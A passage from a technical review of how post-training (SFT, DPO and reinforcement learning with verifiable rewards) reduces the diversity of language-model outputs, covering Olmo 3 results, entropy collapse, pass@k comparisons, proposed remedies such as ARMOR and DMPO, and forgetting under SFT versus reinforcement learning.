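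The n-gram score often moved the other way. On story prompts, it rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the Think lineage while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues read this as varied wording for increasingly similar content. Some of the rise may just be due to repetition within the base model's individual stories, which also lowers an n-gram score.

The first figure in the Instruct row combines the effects of two rounds of SFT. The first round, on the Think data, removed 62% of the base model's variety, and the second restored 24 percentage points of it. This increase from SFT alone is what one would expect if SFT moves a model towards the variety of its data. Instruct-SFT regained at least 40% of the lost variety on eight tasks, including all the summarisation and mathematics tasks, but less than 20% on the other seven, including stories, contested topics and everyday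 requests.

In the Instruct lineage, as in Think, the average net loss of variety after SFT was larger than the loss at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues describe Think as collapsing at SFT and Instruct as collapsing at DPO, but the description of Instruct is too strong. In Instruct, DPO removed more variety than SFT on only six of the 15 tasks. On stories, Instruct lost 49% at SFT and 9% at DPO. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics, it lost 65% at SFT and 11% at DPO. The large DPO losses were on news summaries, mathematics, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and CRUXEval, where the model predicts what a program will output.

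### Two teachers

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's large loss of variety at SFT to the narrow range of answers it copied from its two teachers. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* similarly argues that SFT in general reduces variety because low-entropy fine-tuning data pull the model away from the much more varied text of pre-training.

DeepSeek-R1, one of Think's teachers, was trained to reason with reinforcement learning, which may have already reduced the variety of its answers before Think was trained on them. The −62 therefore shows the stage at which Olmo lost variety, but not which training method originally caused the loss. The same uncertainty applies to text-davinci-002.

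The two-teacher explanation is plausible but untested. The study did not measure how varied the teachers' answers were or train models on answers from different numbers of teachers. Think's SFT data also differ from Instruct's in sources, reasoning and range of tasks, and the two SFT stages start from different models. A better-controlled experiment would keep the starting model, prompts and number of examples fixed and change only how many teachers wrote the answers.

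The explanation for DPO is weaker. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO removed little variety from Think because little was left. But DPO removed about a tenth of Think's remaining variety and more than a third of Instruct's, so the difference remains even after allowing for the starting level. They also suggest that in a collapsed model, the chosen and rejected answers are both near the mode, which makes DPO's gradients small. But the answers come from a fixed dataset, so the model's narrowing does not make them more alike, and every pair has the same weight when DPO training starts. The preference pairs also differ between the lineages, which could account for some of the gap.

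### Wrong answers and right ones

Some of the variety that a model loses in training consists of mistakes. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 8 of 16 attempts and makes a different mistake in each of the other 8. If training eliminates the mistakes, the answers become much more alike, even though no correct solution has disappeared.

To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues calculated embedding diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once for all 16 answers and once for the correct ones alone. The second score covers only prompts with at least two correct answers. These are the results for the base model and the final Instruct model, and the last column divides the drop among correct answers by the drop among all answers:

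| Task | Base: all | Base: correct | Instruct: all | Instruct: correct | Share of the drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

IFEval consists of instructions that require a format software can check, such as a minimum number of words. An answer in the right format can have almost any content, so nearly all the lost variety was among acceptable answers. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MBPP and HumanEval contain programming problems. On HumanEval, most of the base model's variety came from programs that did not work.

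For the final Think model, genuine narrowing accounts for 95% of the lost variety on IFEval and 65% on MBPP. These figures and the ones in the table follow from the published scores, but the paper's own summary gives 83.4% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP. The MBPP figure may be inverted, because 38% is the share of Instruct's loss that came from removing wrong programs. Correcting it to 62–65% would make genuine narrowing, rather than the removal of wrong programs, the main cause of the loss on MBPP. Program structure also supports the higher figure, since structural diversity among correct MBPP programs fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think.

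The split is still approximate. A model that solves more problems has at least two correct answers to more of them, so its score covers a different and probably harder set of prompts than the base model's. HumanEval is the least certain case because the base model solved so few of its problems. The paper reports the base model's success rate on HumanEval as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another.

When a model's correct answers become less varied, a developer gains less from sampling many answers and taking the most common one. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a Think model prevented from reasoning both got about 49% right on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model had twice as much variety among its correct answers, and a majority vote over 16 answers raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

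### Answering without visible reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether long reasoning makes the final answers more alike, for instance by leading every attempt to the same plan. They inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply, so that the Think models had to answer at once. They report that variety did not recover on any task or at any stage, and conclude that the collapse is in the weights, not in the output format.

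The scores support them well for 12 of the 15 tasks. On those tasks, the final Think model's average embedding diversity was 0.118 both with and without reasoning. Switching off reasoning therefore didn't make the answers more varied, but it lowered accuracy from 93% to 75% on GSM8K and from 88% to 56% on HumanEval.

The three summarisation tasks are exceptions. Without reasoning, diversity on Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and on one of the two sets of news articles it rose from 0.091 to 0.220. The summaries also got worse. A GPT-4.1 mini judge preferred the model's summary of a Reddit post to the reference 38% of the time with reasoning and 12.5% without. Much of the recovered diversity may therefore be among poor summaries, but the claim that diversity did not recover on any task is wrong.

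Switching off the reasoning after training also can't show how varied the model would have been if trained on data without reasoning. The scores ignore the reasoning, so a model that reached the same answer through ten different lines of reasoning would look as collapsed as one that reasoned the same way every time.

### Reinforcement learning without SFT

RL-Zero's 93% stands out because it comes from reinforcement learning alone, without a KL penalty. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the RL-Zero models had not learned much, and training that barely changes a model also preserves its variety. On GSM8K, the base model got 56% right on the first attempt, and the RL-Zero models got between 50% and 61%.

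Stories show this most clearly. RL-Zero kept essentially all of the base model's variety, but the judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, which is expected because none of its rewards concerned stories. The final Think and Instruct models each kept 37% of the variety, and the judge preferred their stories in about 97% of comparisons.

One RL-Zero model, the newer of the two code models, did learn a lot. Its success rate on HumanEval rose from 1.6% to 66.5%, and the overall variety of its programs was slightly above the base model's. Among correct programs, however, embedding diversity was 0.071, lower than the base model's 0.123 and even Instruct's 0.091. Structural diversity hardly changed, at 0.58 compared with 0.59, so the evidence for narrowing is mixed even for this model.

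Reinforcement learning alone could also remove variety outside the task it rewarded. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, three of the six RL-Zero models kept only about half of the base model's diversity. The one trained on general tasks beat the base model in 77% of comparisons of answer quality, while the one trained to follow instructions won only 33%. A separate run in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) also lost variety within and across prompts over 200 steps of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

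Think, Instruct and RL-Zero all had no KL penalty during reinforcement learning, so its absence cannot explain why RL-Zero ended up more varied. Karouzos and colleagues use RL-Zero as their example when they suggest that removing the penalty may help preserve variety. In theory, if all correct answers earn equal rewards, a KL penalty would help keep those answers in their original proportions.

### The effect of temperature

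All these comparisons used a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's recommended temperature is 1.0. At its recommended settings, the base model's average embedding diversity was 0.368 instead of 0.323. Karouzos and colleagues reasonably consider this difference too small to explain a 62% loss, but they re-tested only the base model.

Sampling at a low temperature can exaggerate the gap between a varied model and a narrow one. Suppose the base model gives four answers 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the trained model gives them 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the time at a temperature of 1. That variety is equivalent to 3.3 equally common answers before training and 1.9 after, so training preserved 58% of it. At a temperature of 0.6, the figures fall to 2.8 and 1.2, and the same training appears to have preserved only 45%. Other experiments found large losses even at a temperature of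 1, so a low temperature is unlikely to account for most of the effect.

### Stage-by-stage results from other open models

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, ran one of these experiments on two earlier models in the same family, OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 7B. They chose 53 story prompts from Reddit, each with 50 human stories written before language models were common. The models wrote 50 stories per prompt, each continuing from the first 20 tokens of a different human story. SFT and DPO both reduced variety, and the final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had little further effect. DPO lowered recall much more than SFT did. Recall is the share of human stories that fall within the region of embedding space covered by the model's stories.

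That conclusion is almost the opposite of the Olmo 3 result for stories, where both lineages lost far more at SFT. Other studies of creative writing are just as divided about which of the two stages removes more:

| Study | Model | Measure of variety | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B, both lineages | Embedding distance per prompt | SFT |
| Peeperkorn and colleagues | OLMo 7B, OLMo 2 7B | Coverage of human stories | DPO |
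| Zhang and colleagues | Tülu 3 70B | Embedding distance per prompt | SFT |

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens, as OLMo 2 models wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT lowered it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO lowered it more than SFT did, by 25.6% compared with 14.9%. So even for OLMo 2 7B, which stage reduces variety more depends on whether one measures the number of plausible next tokens or how much of human storytelling the finished stories cover.

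In a study of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo, the two kinds of variety pointed to different stages within a single set of outputs. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, gave each version of the model the opening of a human short story and had it write five continuations. Their largest source was 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*. For these stories, the variance of writing style was as follows:

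| Stage | Across stories, relative to human authors | Between continuations of one opening, relative to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.03 | 1 |
| SFT | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| DPO | 0.49 | 0.37–0.43 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.52 | 0.37–0.43 |

Nearly all the loss of variety across stories came at SFT, while most of the loss between continuations of the same opening came at DPO. The base model's style varied six times as much as the human authors' did. SFT brought this variation close to the human level, and DPO then cut it to about half. SFT therefore looks like the main problem only when compared with the base model alone. But SFT also moved the average style further from that of the human stories, so the writing did not become more human even though its variation came closer to the human level.

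The base model was a poor standard in other ways too. About 47% of its sentences expressed conflict, compared with 20% in the human continuations. Post-training lowered this to 7.5%, below the human figure.

Some of the loss of variety attributed to SFT may come from the chat template, the fixed layout that marks a user's message. Unlike base models, later versions usually receive the request in this template. Li and colleagues warn that their step from base model to SFT changes both the weights and the prompt. Peeperkorn and colleagues prompted the same trained models with and without the template and found that it narrowed the stories further in nearly every comparison. For a fairer baseline, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) prompts its base models with three example answers, in one version with formatting marks and in another without.

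For DPO, as for SFT, the training data may matter as much as the method. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sampled 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Elara", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker". These words are uncommon in published fiction and pre-training data but do occur in preference data that the developers of all four models probably used. Lighthouse stories are infrequent even in post-training data, so the data alone don't explain why the models write so many of them. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that alignment algorithms greatly amplified a small dataset.

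The studies agree more about the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It changed variety much less than the earlier stages did in the Olmo 3 lineages, in Peeperkorn and colleagues' stories and in the 32-billion-parameter model. This does not show that reinforcement learning is harmless in general, because the earlier stages had already narrowed the models and the rewards had little to do with stories. For Olmo 3 Instruct, GSM8K was also a large exception to the average. Answers on GSM8K are directly checkable, and the last stage removed 37% of the base model's variety there.

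Only one of these comparisons includes PPO. *Beyond Surface Alignment* also measured the branching factor in public models from the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects, again on stories. SFT reduced it the most, and PPO and DPO then reduced it further by similar amounts. Iterative DPO, which repeats DPO over several rounds, preserved part of the variety.

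## Reasoning models trained with automatic checks: entropy and pass@k

In Olmo 3's Think and Instruct lineages, SFT and DPO had already narrowed the models before reinforcement learning began. The effect of reinforcement learning alone is clearer in runs that train a base model directly on mathematics or code. These runs use the same algorithms as RLHF, usually PPO or GRPO, so the policy still learns from its own answers and learns little about answers it rarely produces. An automatic check replaces the reward model, typically giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

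Some causes of collapse in RLHF therefore don't apply. Annotators' taste for typical text doesn't affect the reward, and a small error in a reward model can't favor one correct answer over another. If all correct answers get the same reward and training includes a KL penalty, the target distribution keeps them in their original proportions, but many of these runs have no penalty. The results are a poor guide to open-ended requests, such as writing a poem, where a model that always gives the same response loses variety. A mathematics problem usually has one right final answer, so a model loses nothing by always giving it.

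GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, and the advantage is

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one answer in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. DAPO, a popular variant, drops the KL penalty and discards groups that are all correct or all wrong, since they produce no update. It also raises PPO's upper clipping limit, so a token's probability can grow by 28% instead of 20% before its gradient becomes zero.

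### The early fall in entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models from four families with GRPO and two other algorithms, without a KL penalty. Entropy fell almost at once and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. The results fit the formula

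R = −a·exp(H) + b

where R is accuracy on validation problems, H is the policy's entropy per token, and a and b are fitted constants. At zero entropy, R equals b − a, so the formula predicts a ceiling that the policy reaches when its entropy runs out.

The exponential form makes little difference at low entropy, where exp(H) is close to 1 + H and the curve is almost a straight line. The model in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) had an entropy of 0.37 nats per token before training. By the time entropy has fallen by 73% from that level, the formula predicts 76% of the gain in accuracy, and a straight line predicts 73%. The fit also doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gain, because both change steadily during the same run.

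### Why likely tokens with high advantages lower entropy

Cui and colleagues explain the fall by the covariance between a token's log probability and its advantage. The argument starts with the effect of a single logit. Raising the logit of answer i changes the entropy at a rate of

−π_i (log π_i + H)

The average of log π is −H, so the expression in brackets is positive for answers with an above-average log probability. Raising their logits lowers entropy, and raising the logits of rarer answers increases it. Adding this up over all the answers gives, for a small update,

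change in entropy ≈ −Cov( log π_i, change in logit i )

The covariance weights each answer by its probability. In a policy-gradient step, the logit of answer i changes by the learning rate times the answer's probability π_i times its advantage, so entropy falls when likely answers also have high advantages.

In the earlier example, the policy gave four answers probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. When the first three were correct, one step changed the logits by +0.07, +0.01, +0.01 and −0.09. The covariance is 0.038, and entropy falls by the same amount, from 0.940 to 0.902 nats. If the common answer were wrong and the other three correct, entropy would rise by about 0.11 nats. When a base model can already solve many of its training problems, its common answer is usually correct, so its entropy falls.

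PPO's clipping also affects entropy. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing the upper limit on a token's probability ratio raised entropy during mathematics training, and removing the lower limit reduced it. The paper attributes a separate fall in entropy to suppressing wrong lines of reasoning. Two runs can therefore learn equally well but end with different entropies because of their clipping settings.

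Cui and colleagues propose two remedies that act only on the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov sets the gradients of some of these tokens to zero, while KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. According to verl's *Recipe*, the page that documents their code, the better of the two methods beat GRPO's average score by 2.0 points on a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points on a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model gained 15.0 points on the 2024 AIME and 14.6 on the 2025 AIME, or between four and five more problems out of 30 on each.

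Later results are less favourable. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy at 3 billion parameters, but its 7-billion-parameter run failed. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. The answers grew until they reached the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every answer in a group then failed, so GRPO had no differences to learn from and Clip-Cov had few tokens to act on.

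### Base models that win with enough attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these runs teach a model to solve new problems or only to solve more reliably the ones it already can. It compares base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by GRPO on mathematics. The trained models solved more problems at pass@1, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. Code and visual problems showed the same pattern, although those comparisons mostly started from instruction-tuned models.

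A model can improve on average and still solve fewer problems. Suppose there are two problems, A and B. The base model solves A 30% of the time and B 2% of the time, while the trained model solves A 90% of the time and B 0.1% of the time. Their average scores are:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |

Training can produce this because a group of eight base-model answers to B contains a correct one only 15% of the time, and the other 85% of groups give no update. Meanwhile, training on A may reinforce a habit that works for A but fails for B, such as looking for a formula when B requires checking cases. Because the model uses the same weights for both problems, it gets worse at B, with few updates from B to correct this.

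Sampling and shared weights are more likely causes of this loss, which the RLHF target distribution does not explain. With a weak penalty, the target distribution puts almost all of its probability on correct answers to B, so a policy that stops solving B has moved away from its target.

After training, more of the mathematics problems had success rates near 100%, but more also had a rate of zero. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 gradually fell. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems to check whether the base model had guessed. Among the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, 24 of the 25 that the base model solved had at least one valid line of reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model, so lucky guesses don't explain the base model's coverage there.

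They tested several possible causes:

- Algorithm: PPO, GRPO and four other algorithms gave similar results. Their pass@1 scores were all 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256.
- Entropy: Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped slightly, but the base model still won. Lost entropy is therefore only part of the explanation.
- Group size: Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 slightly improved pass@k, without closing the gap.
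- KL penalty: A penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128.

The last result is odd, since a penalty should keep the policy closer to the broader base model. Kirk and colleagues' summarisation models also lost variety under a stronger penalty.

A distilled model did better than its base model at every number of attempts. Its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, could supply solutions that the student would hardly ever have found by sampling. But DeepSeek-R1 had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so the comparison is stronger evidence that a better teacher helps than that reinforcement learning is limited. Imitation can also reduce coverage, as it did when Dang and colleagues repeatedly trained small models on the same worked solutions.

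### Can longer training reach new problems?

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model bounds what current training can achieve, but leave open whether larger runs could surpass it. Their evidence that every successful line of reasoning already exists in the base model is weaker than their pass@k results. Part of that evidence is a comparison in which the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but it covered only two problems. Whether a solution "already exists" also depends on how many attempts are allowed. Training that raises the success rate on a problem from one in a million to 10% makes a practical difference, even though the base model could technically solve it before.

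*ProRL* (2025), a later paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues, reports that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for reinforcement learning with a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of the training problems.

These claims are compatible with the results for ordinary runs. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts. A group of 16 answers contains a correct one only 0.16% of the time, so the model learns almost nothing from this problem directly. If training on easier, related problems raises its success rate to 1%, the share of groups with a correct answer rises to 15%. Longer training can then build on an ability that a short run could not reach. But length alone is not enough, since pass@256 kept falling as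 training continued in Yue and colleagues' run, and long GRPO runs can fail altogether.

### Rehearsing the initial model's answers

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual reverse-KL penalty narrows the policy, but that removing it leaves nothing to preserve earlier knowledge. Their method, DPH-RL, instead penalises either the forward KL from the initial policy or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL from each of two distributions to their midpoint. DPH-RL samples answers from the initial policy and trains the current policy to keep producing them. This "rehearsal mechanism", as they call it, is close to SFT on the initial policy's answers.

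In experiments on mathematics and database queries, DPH-RL improved both pass@1 and pass@k. It does not need to run a reference model during training, and *The Choice of Divergence* reports that it uses about as much compute as GRPO. The paper recommends the Jensen–Shannon version, which does less than forward KL to preserve rare answers. If the initial policy gives an answer 2% probability and its probability under the current policy approaches zero, that answer adds at most 0.007 nats to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, while its contribution to forward KL grows without limit.

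The pass@k results are evidence of broader coverage, but they don't show how many different solutions the model gives to one problem. The method also depends on what the initial model can do. On hard problems, that model may produce too few correct answers to train on.

### DMPO: matching probabilities within a group

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also want the effect of forward KL, but nobody can sample directly from the ideal distribution over all solutions, so their method, DMPO, works with the answers in each GRPO group. It gives each answer a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the answer's reward, and computes the policy's share for that answer from exp(average log probability per token). It then adds the mean squared difference between the two sets of shares to the GRPO loss.

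They tested it on problems such as finding a short route through a set of cities, where many solutions are valid but few are close to the best. The reward rises with the quality of the solution. In the main comparisons, these were the average scores:

| Test | GRPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Solution quality, problems in text | 40.1% | 43.9% |
| Solution quality, problems with images | 38.4% | 43.1% |
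| Accuracy, six mathematics benchmarks | 42.5% | 44.5% |

Clip-Cov scored 42.3% on the mathematics benchmarks, about the same as GRPO.

To test diversity, Li and colleagues let the models attempt each image problem up to 16 times. The share of problems with at least one valid solution was almost the same for GRPO (96.0%) and DMPO (97.9%), but DMPO's solution quality reached 58.3%, compared with 51.9% for GRPO. This suggests that DMPO's extra attempts included better alternatives. However, DMPO's single-attempt quality score was only 25.9% in this test, far below the 43.1% in the main comparison, so its absolute scores are uncertain. Li and colleagues did not directly count different solutions.

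DMPO's token entropy was also lower than GRPO's. One possible reason is that the added term keeps pushing probability towards high-reward answers, as well as evening out equally good ones. With α = 1/15, the setting used, an answer should get 4.5 times the probability share of one that scores 0.1 lower. To match that ratio, its average log probability would have to be 1.5 nats per token higher, which is much more than the usual difference between answers from one policy. Without the GRPO loss, the added term gave a quality score of 38.5%, almost the same as GRPO alone. DMPO's gains may come partly from a stronger reward signal, so they are limited evidence that reverse KL was the problem.

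### ARMOR: adding a correct answer from an earlier checkpoint

A policy can keep its reverse-KL penalty low while almost never using a rare solution. If the reference model uses one method 98% of the time and another 2%, a policy that uses the second only once in a million attempts has a reverse KL of 0.02 nats and a forward KL of 0.18 nats.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, found a similar gap in training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its validation score was about to decline, then continued from that checkpoint with different KL penalties. Penalties of up to β = 0.1 only delayed the decline. With β = 1, the score neither declined nor improved. Measured after 100 further steps, the reverse KL from the checkpoint fell sharply as the penalty increased, but the forward KL fell much more slowly.

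They attribute this to reverse KL's mode-seeking nature. Their main experiments complicate that explanation because they put the K3 estimate in the loss, which Shah and colleagues showed gives a forward-KL gradient for each token. Validation scores followed the same pattern with another estimator that does give the reverse-KL gradient, so the KL direction doesn't seem to be decisive. Both versions use text sampled from the policy. If the policy never begins a certain kind of solution, the samples contain no text from which either penalty could restore it.

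ARMOR addresses this by adding a correct answer from the reference model to each group of 15 answers from the policy. This anchor receives a positive advantage, so training makes it more probable. ARMOR also replaces the policy in PPO's probability ratio with a mixture of the policy and the reference. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the mixture is about 94% policy. If a useful token's probability has fallen to 1% in the policy but is 50% in the reference, the usual upper limit stops its gradient once the policy's probability reaches 1.28%. The mixture raises that point to about 2.2%, so the policy can recover the token faster.

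The table compares the best checkpoints before and after ARMOR, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks. QAE is another GRPO variant.

| Model and starting method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | pass@16 before | pass@16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 40.6% | 45.8% | 60.5% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 43.1% | 44.8% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 45.6% | 54.3% | 70.6% | 72.2% |

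Accuracy improved without a loss of pass@16, although coverage improved much less. These comparisons start from models already trained with reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether ARMOR would match the original base model at large k. Huang and colleagues also chose checkpoints by their scores on AIME 2024, one of the three benchmarks.

When tested separately, the anchors kept training stable but gave a lower peak, while the mixed ratio gave a higher peak than DAPO before performance declined. Sampling the anchors adds about 25% to the computation needed to generate answers. ARMOR uses a problem only if the policy's own answers include both successes and failures, so it can preserve a solution the policy is starting to lose but cannot help with a problem on which every current attempt fails.

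### PrAg-PO: varying the prompt

*PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the policy update largely unchanged and varies the instruction template around each problem. Some templates call for free-form reasoning, some for separate reasoning and answer sections, and some for the model to check its work. All the answers in a group use the same template. Templates that require a particular format also have their own format reward of up to 1, which equals the reward for a correct answer.

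They trained three models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on about 8,500 mathematics problems, using 13 templates for two models and 35 for the third. With a single standard template at test time, the best checkpoints had these accuracies, averaged over all test questions:

| Model | GRPO | DAPO | PrAg-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.4% | 49.6% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.5% | 57.6% | 62.3% |
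| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.1% | 60.7% | 62.0% |

The evidence is stronger for stability than for variety. The comparison runs collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, whereas PrAg-PO could continue beyond 2,000. Lu and colleagues say it may still collapse eventually. Without the format rewards, the Qwen2.5 model ignored the templates and collapsed at about 1,500 steps. Increasing GRPO's KL penalty to β = 0.04 also delayed collapse, but accuracy was much lower.

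As evidence of variety, Lu and colleagues show one model's solutions to the same problem under three templates, which differ in layout but use similar mathematics. A model could adapt to every template and still give nearly the same answer each time it sees the same one, and they report no pass@k or diversity score that would rule this out. Token entropy was steadier than under DAPO, but not consistently higher.

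### When falling entropy is learning

For one problem, let c be the share of correct answers. The policy's entropy is then

H = h(c) + c·H_correct + (1 − c)·H_wrong

where h(c) is the uncertainty over whether an answer is correct, and the other terms measure variety among correct and wrong answers. Suppose a policy is correct half the time, dividing its correct answers equally among four methods and its wrong ones among eight mistakes. Its entropy is 2.43 nats. If training removes the mistakes but keeps all four methods, entropy falls to 1.39 without any useful loss. If it also removes three of the methods, entropy falls to zero.

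Both trained policies get every answer right, so neither accuracy nor pass@k can distinguish them. Token entropy can't either, because it combines all three terms and also counts differences in wording. A developer has to sample many answers to held-out problems at several checkpoints, then compare accuracy, pass@k and the methods used in correct answers:

| Accuracy | pass@k at large k | Variety of correct methods | Likely explanation |
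|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Holds or rises | Holds | The policy is learning to avoid mistakes |
| Rises | Holds | Falls | It is settling on fewer correct methods |
| Rises | Falls | Holds or falls | It is losing some harder problems |
| Falls | Falls | Any | The run is overfitting or failing |

Settling on fewer correct methods is harmless if users need only the answer, but it matters if they want alternative methods or if the abandoned ones would help with later problems. Losing the ability to solve some hard problems is more serious, but mainly when the developer plans to use many attempts per problem or train the model further.

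Entropy alone predicts these outcomes poorly. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, one method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, but its 7-billion-parameter model still scored 71.0% on MATH500 with greedy decoding. DAPO had the highest greedy accuracy at that size, 77.2%, but its pass@64 was lower than KL-Cov's (92.6% versus 94.0%). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to these runs, describes some cases where low entropy was "productive sharpening" and one where entropy stayed high while accuracy moved erratically. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, collapse often came with sharp rises in entropy, so an alarm that responds only to low entropy could miss a failing run.

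## Forgetting: where reinforcement learning is the more stable method

Training a model on a new task can make it worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. In most experiments, SFT causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the textbook labels for the two directions of KL. SFT's forward KL is called mode-covering, so it should keep some probability on everything the model did before, while reinforcement learning's reverse KL is called mode-seeking, so it should abandon old behaviour for new.

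Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained models from the Llama and Qwen families on one task at a time: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The SFT data were correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with an automatic check. They then tested each model on the tasks it hadn't trained on, along with competition mathematics and two safety benchmarks. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points:

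| Model and trained task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

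A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting under SFT, but the model then learned less of the new task, even with more epochs.

Some of this forgetting may be shallow. After SFT on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 in ordinary chat fell from 41.6% to 0.0%, while after GRPO it was 42.0%. A win rate of zero probably means that the model had started answering chat requests in the style of its puzzle data, not that it had lost the ability to chat. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little retraining or a well-chosen prompt restored lost abilities.

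### What SFT covers

SFT on a new task uses the forward KL to train the model to cover a target distribution, but that target contains only the new task's answers. If the training set is all arithmetic puzzles, the loss stays the same when the model loses an old ability such as writing essays.

The reward objective doesn't include old tasks either. Software normally computes the KL penalty, if there is one, on prompts from the new task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that such a penalty can prevent forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old. The penalty can't explain the results in the table above, because GRPO without it had much the same balance of gains and losses, except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

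The two methods differ more in how strongly they change the weights that all tasks share. If the policy gives a token in the training text a probability of 5%, SFT raises that token's logit in proportion to 0.95. Text from another model contains many such tokens, including some that differ only in style from what the policy would generate. Reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own text, which consists mostly of tokens that already had a high probability. For a token with a probability of 90%, the factor is 0.1, and reinforcement learning multiplies it by an advantage that may be positive, negative or zero.

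### The two-peak illustration

Chen and colleagues illustrate forgetting with bell curves. The ideal policy has an old peak at −3, representing what the model already knows, with 75% of the probability. The other 25% is in a new peak at 3.5, representing the new task.

They first gave the policy a single bell curve, starting on the old peak, and trained it until its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. Its overlap with the old peak fell by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. The policy therefore forgot slightly less under forward KL, as the textbook labels would suggest.

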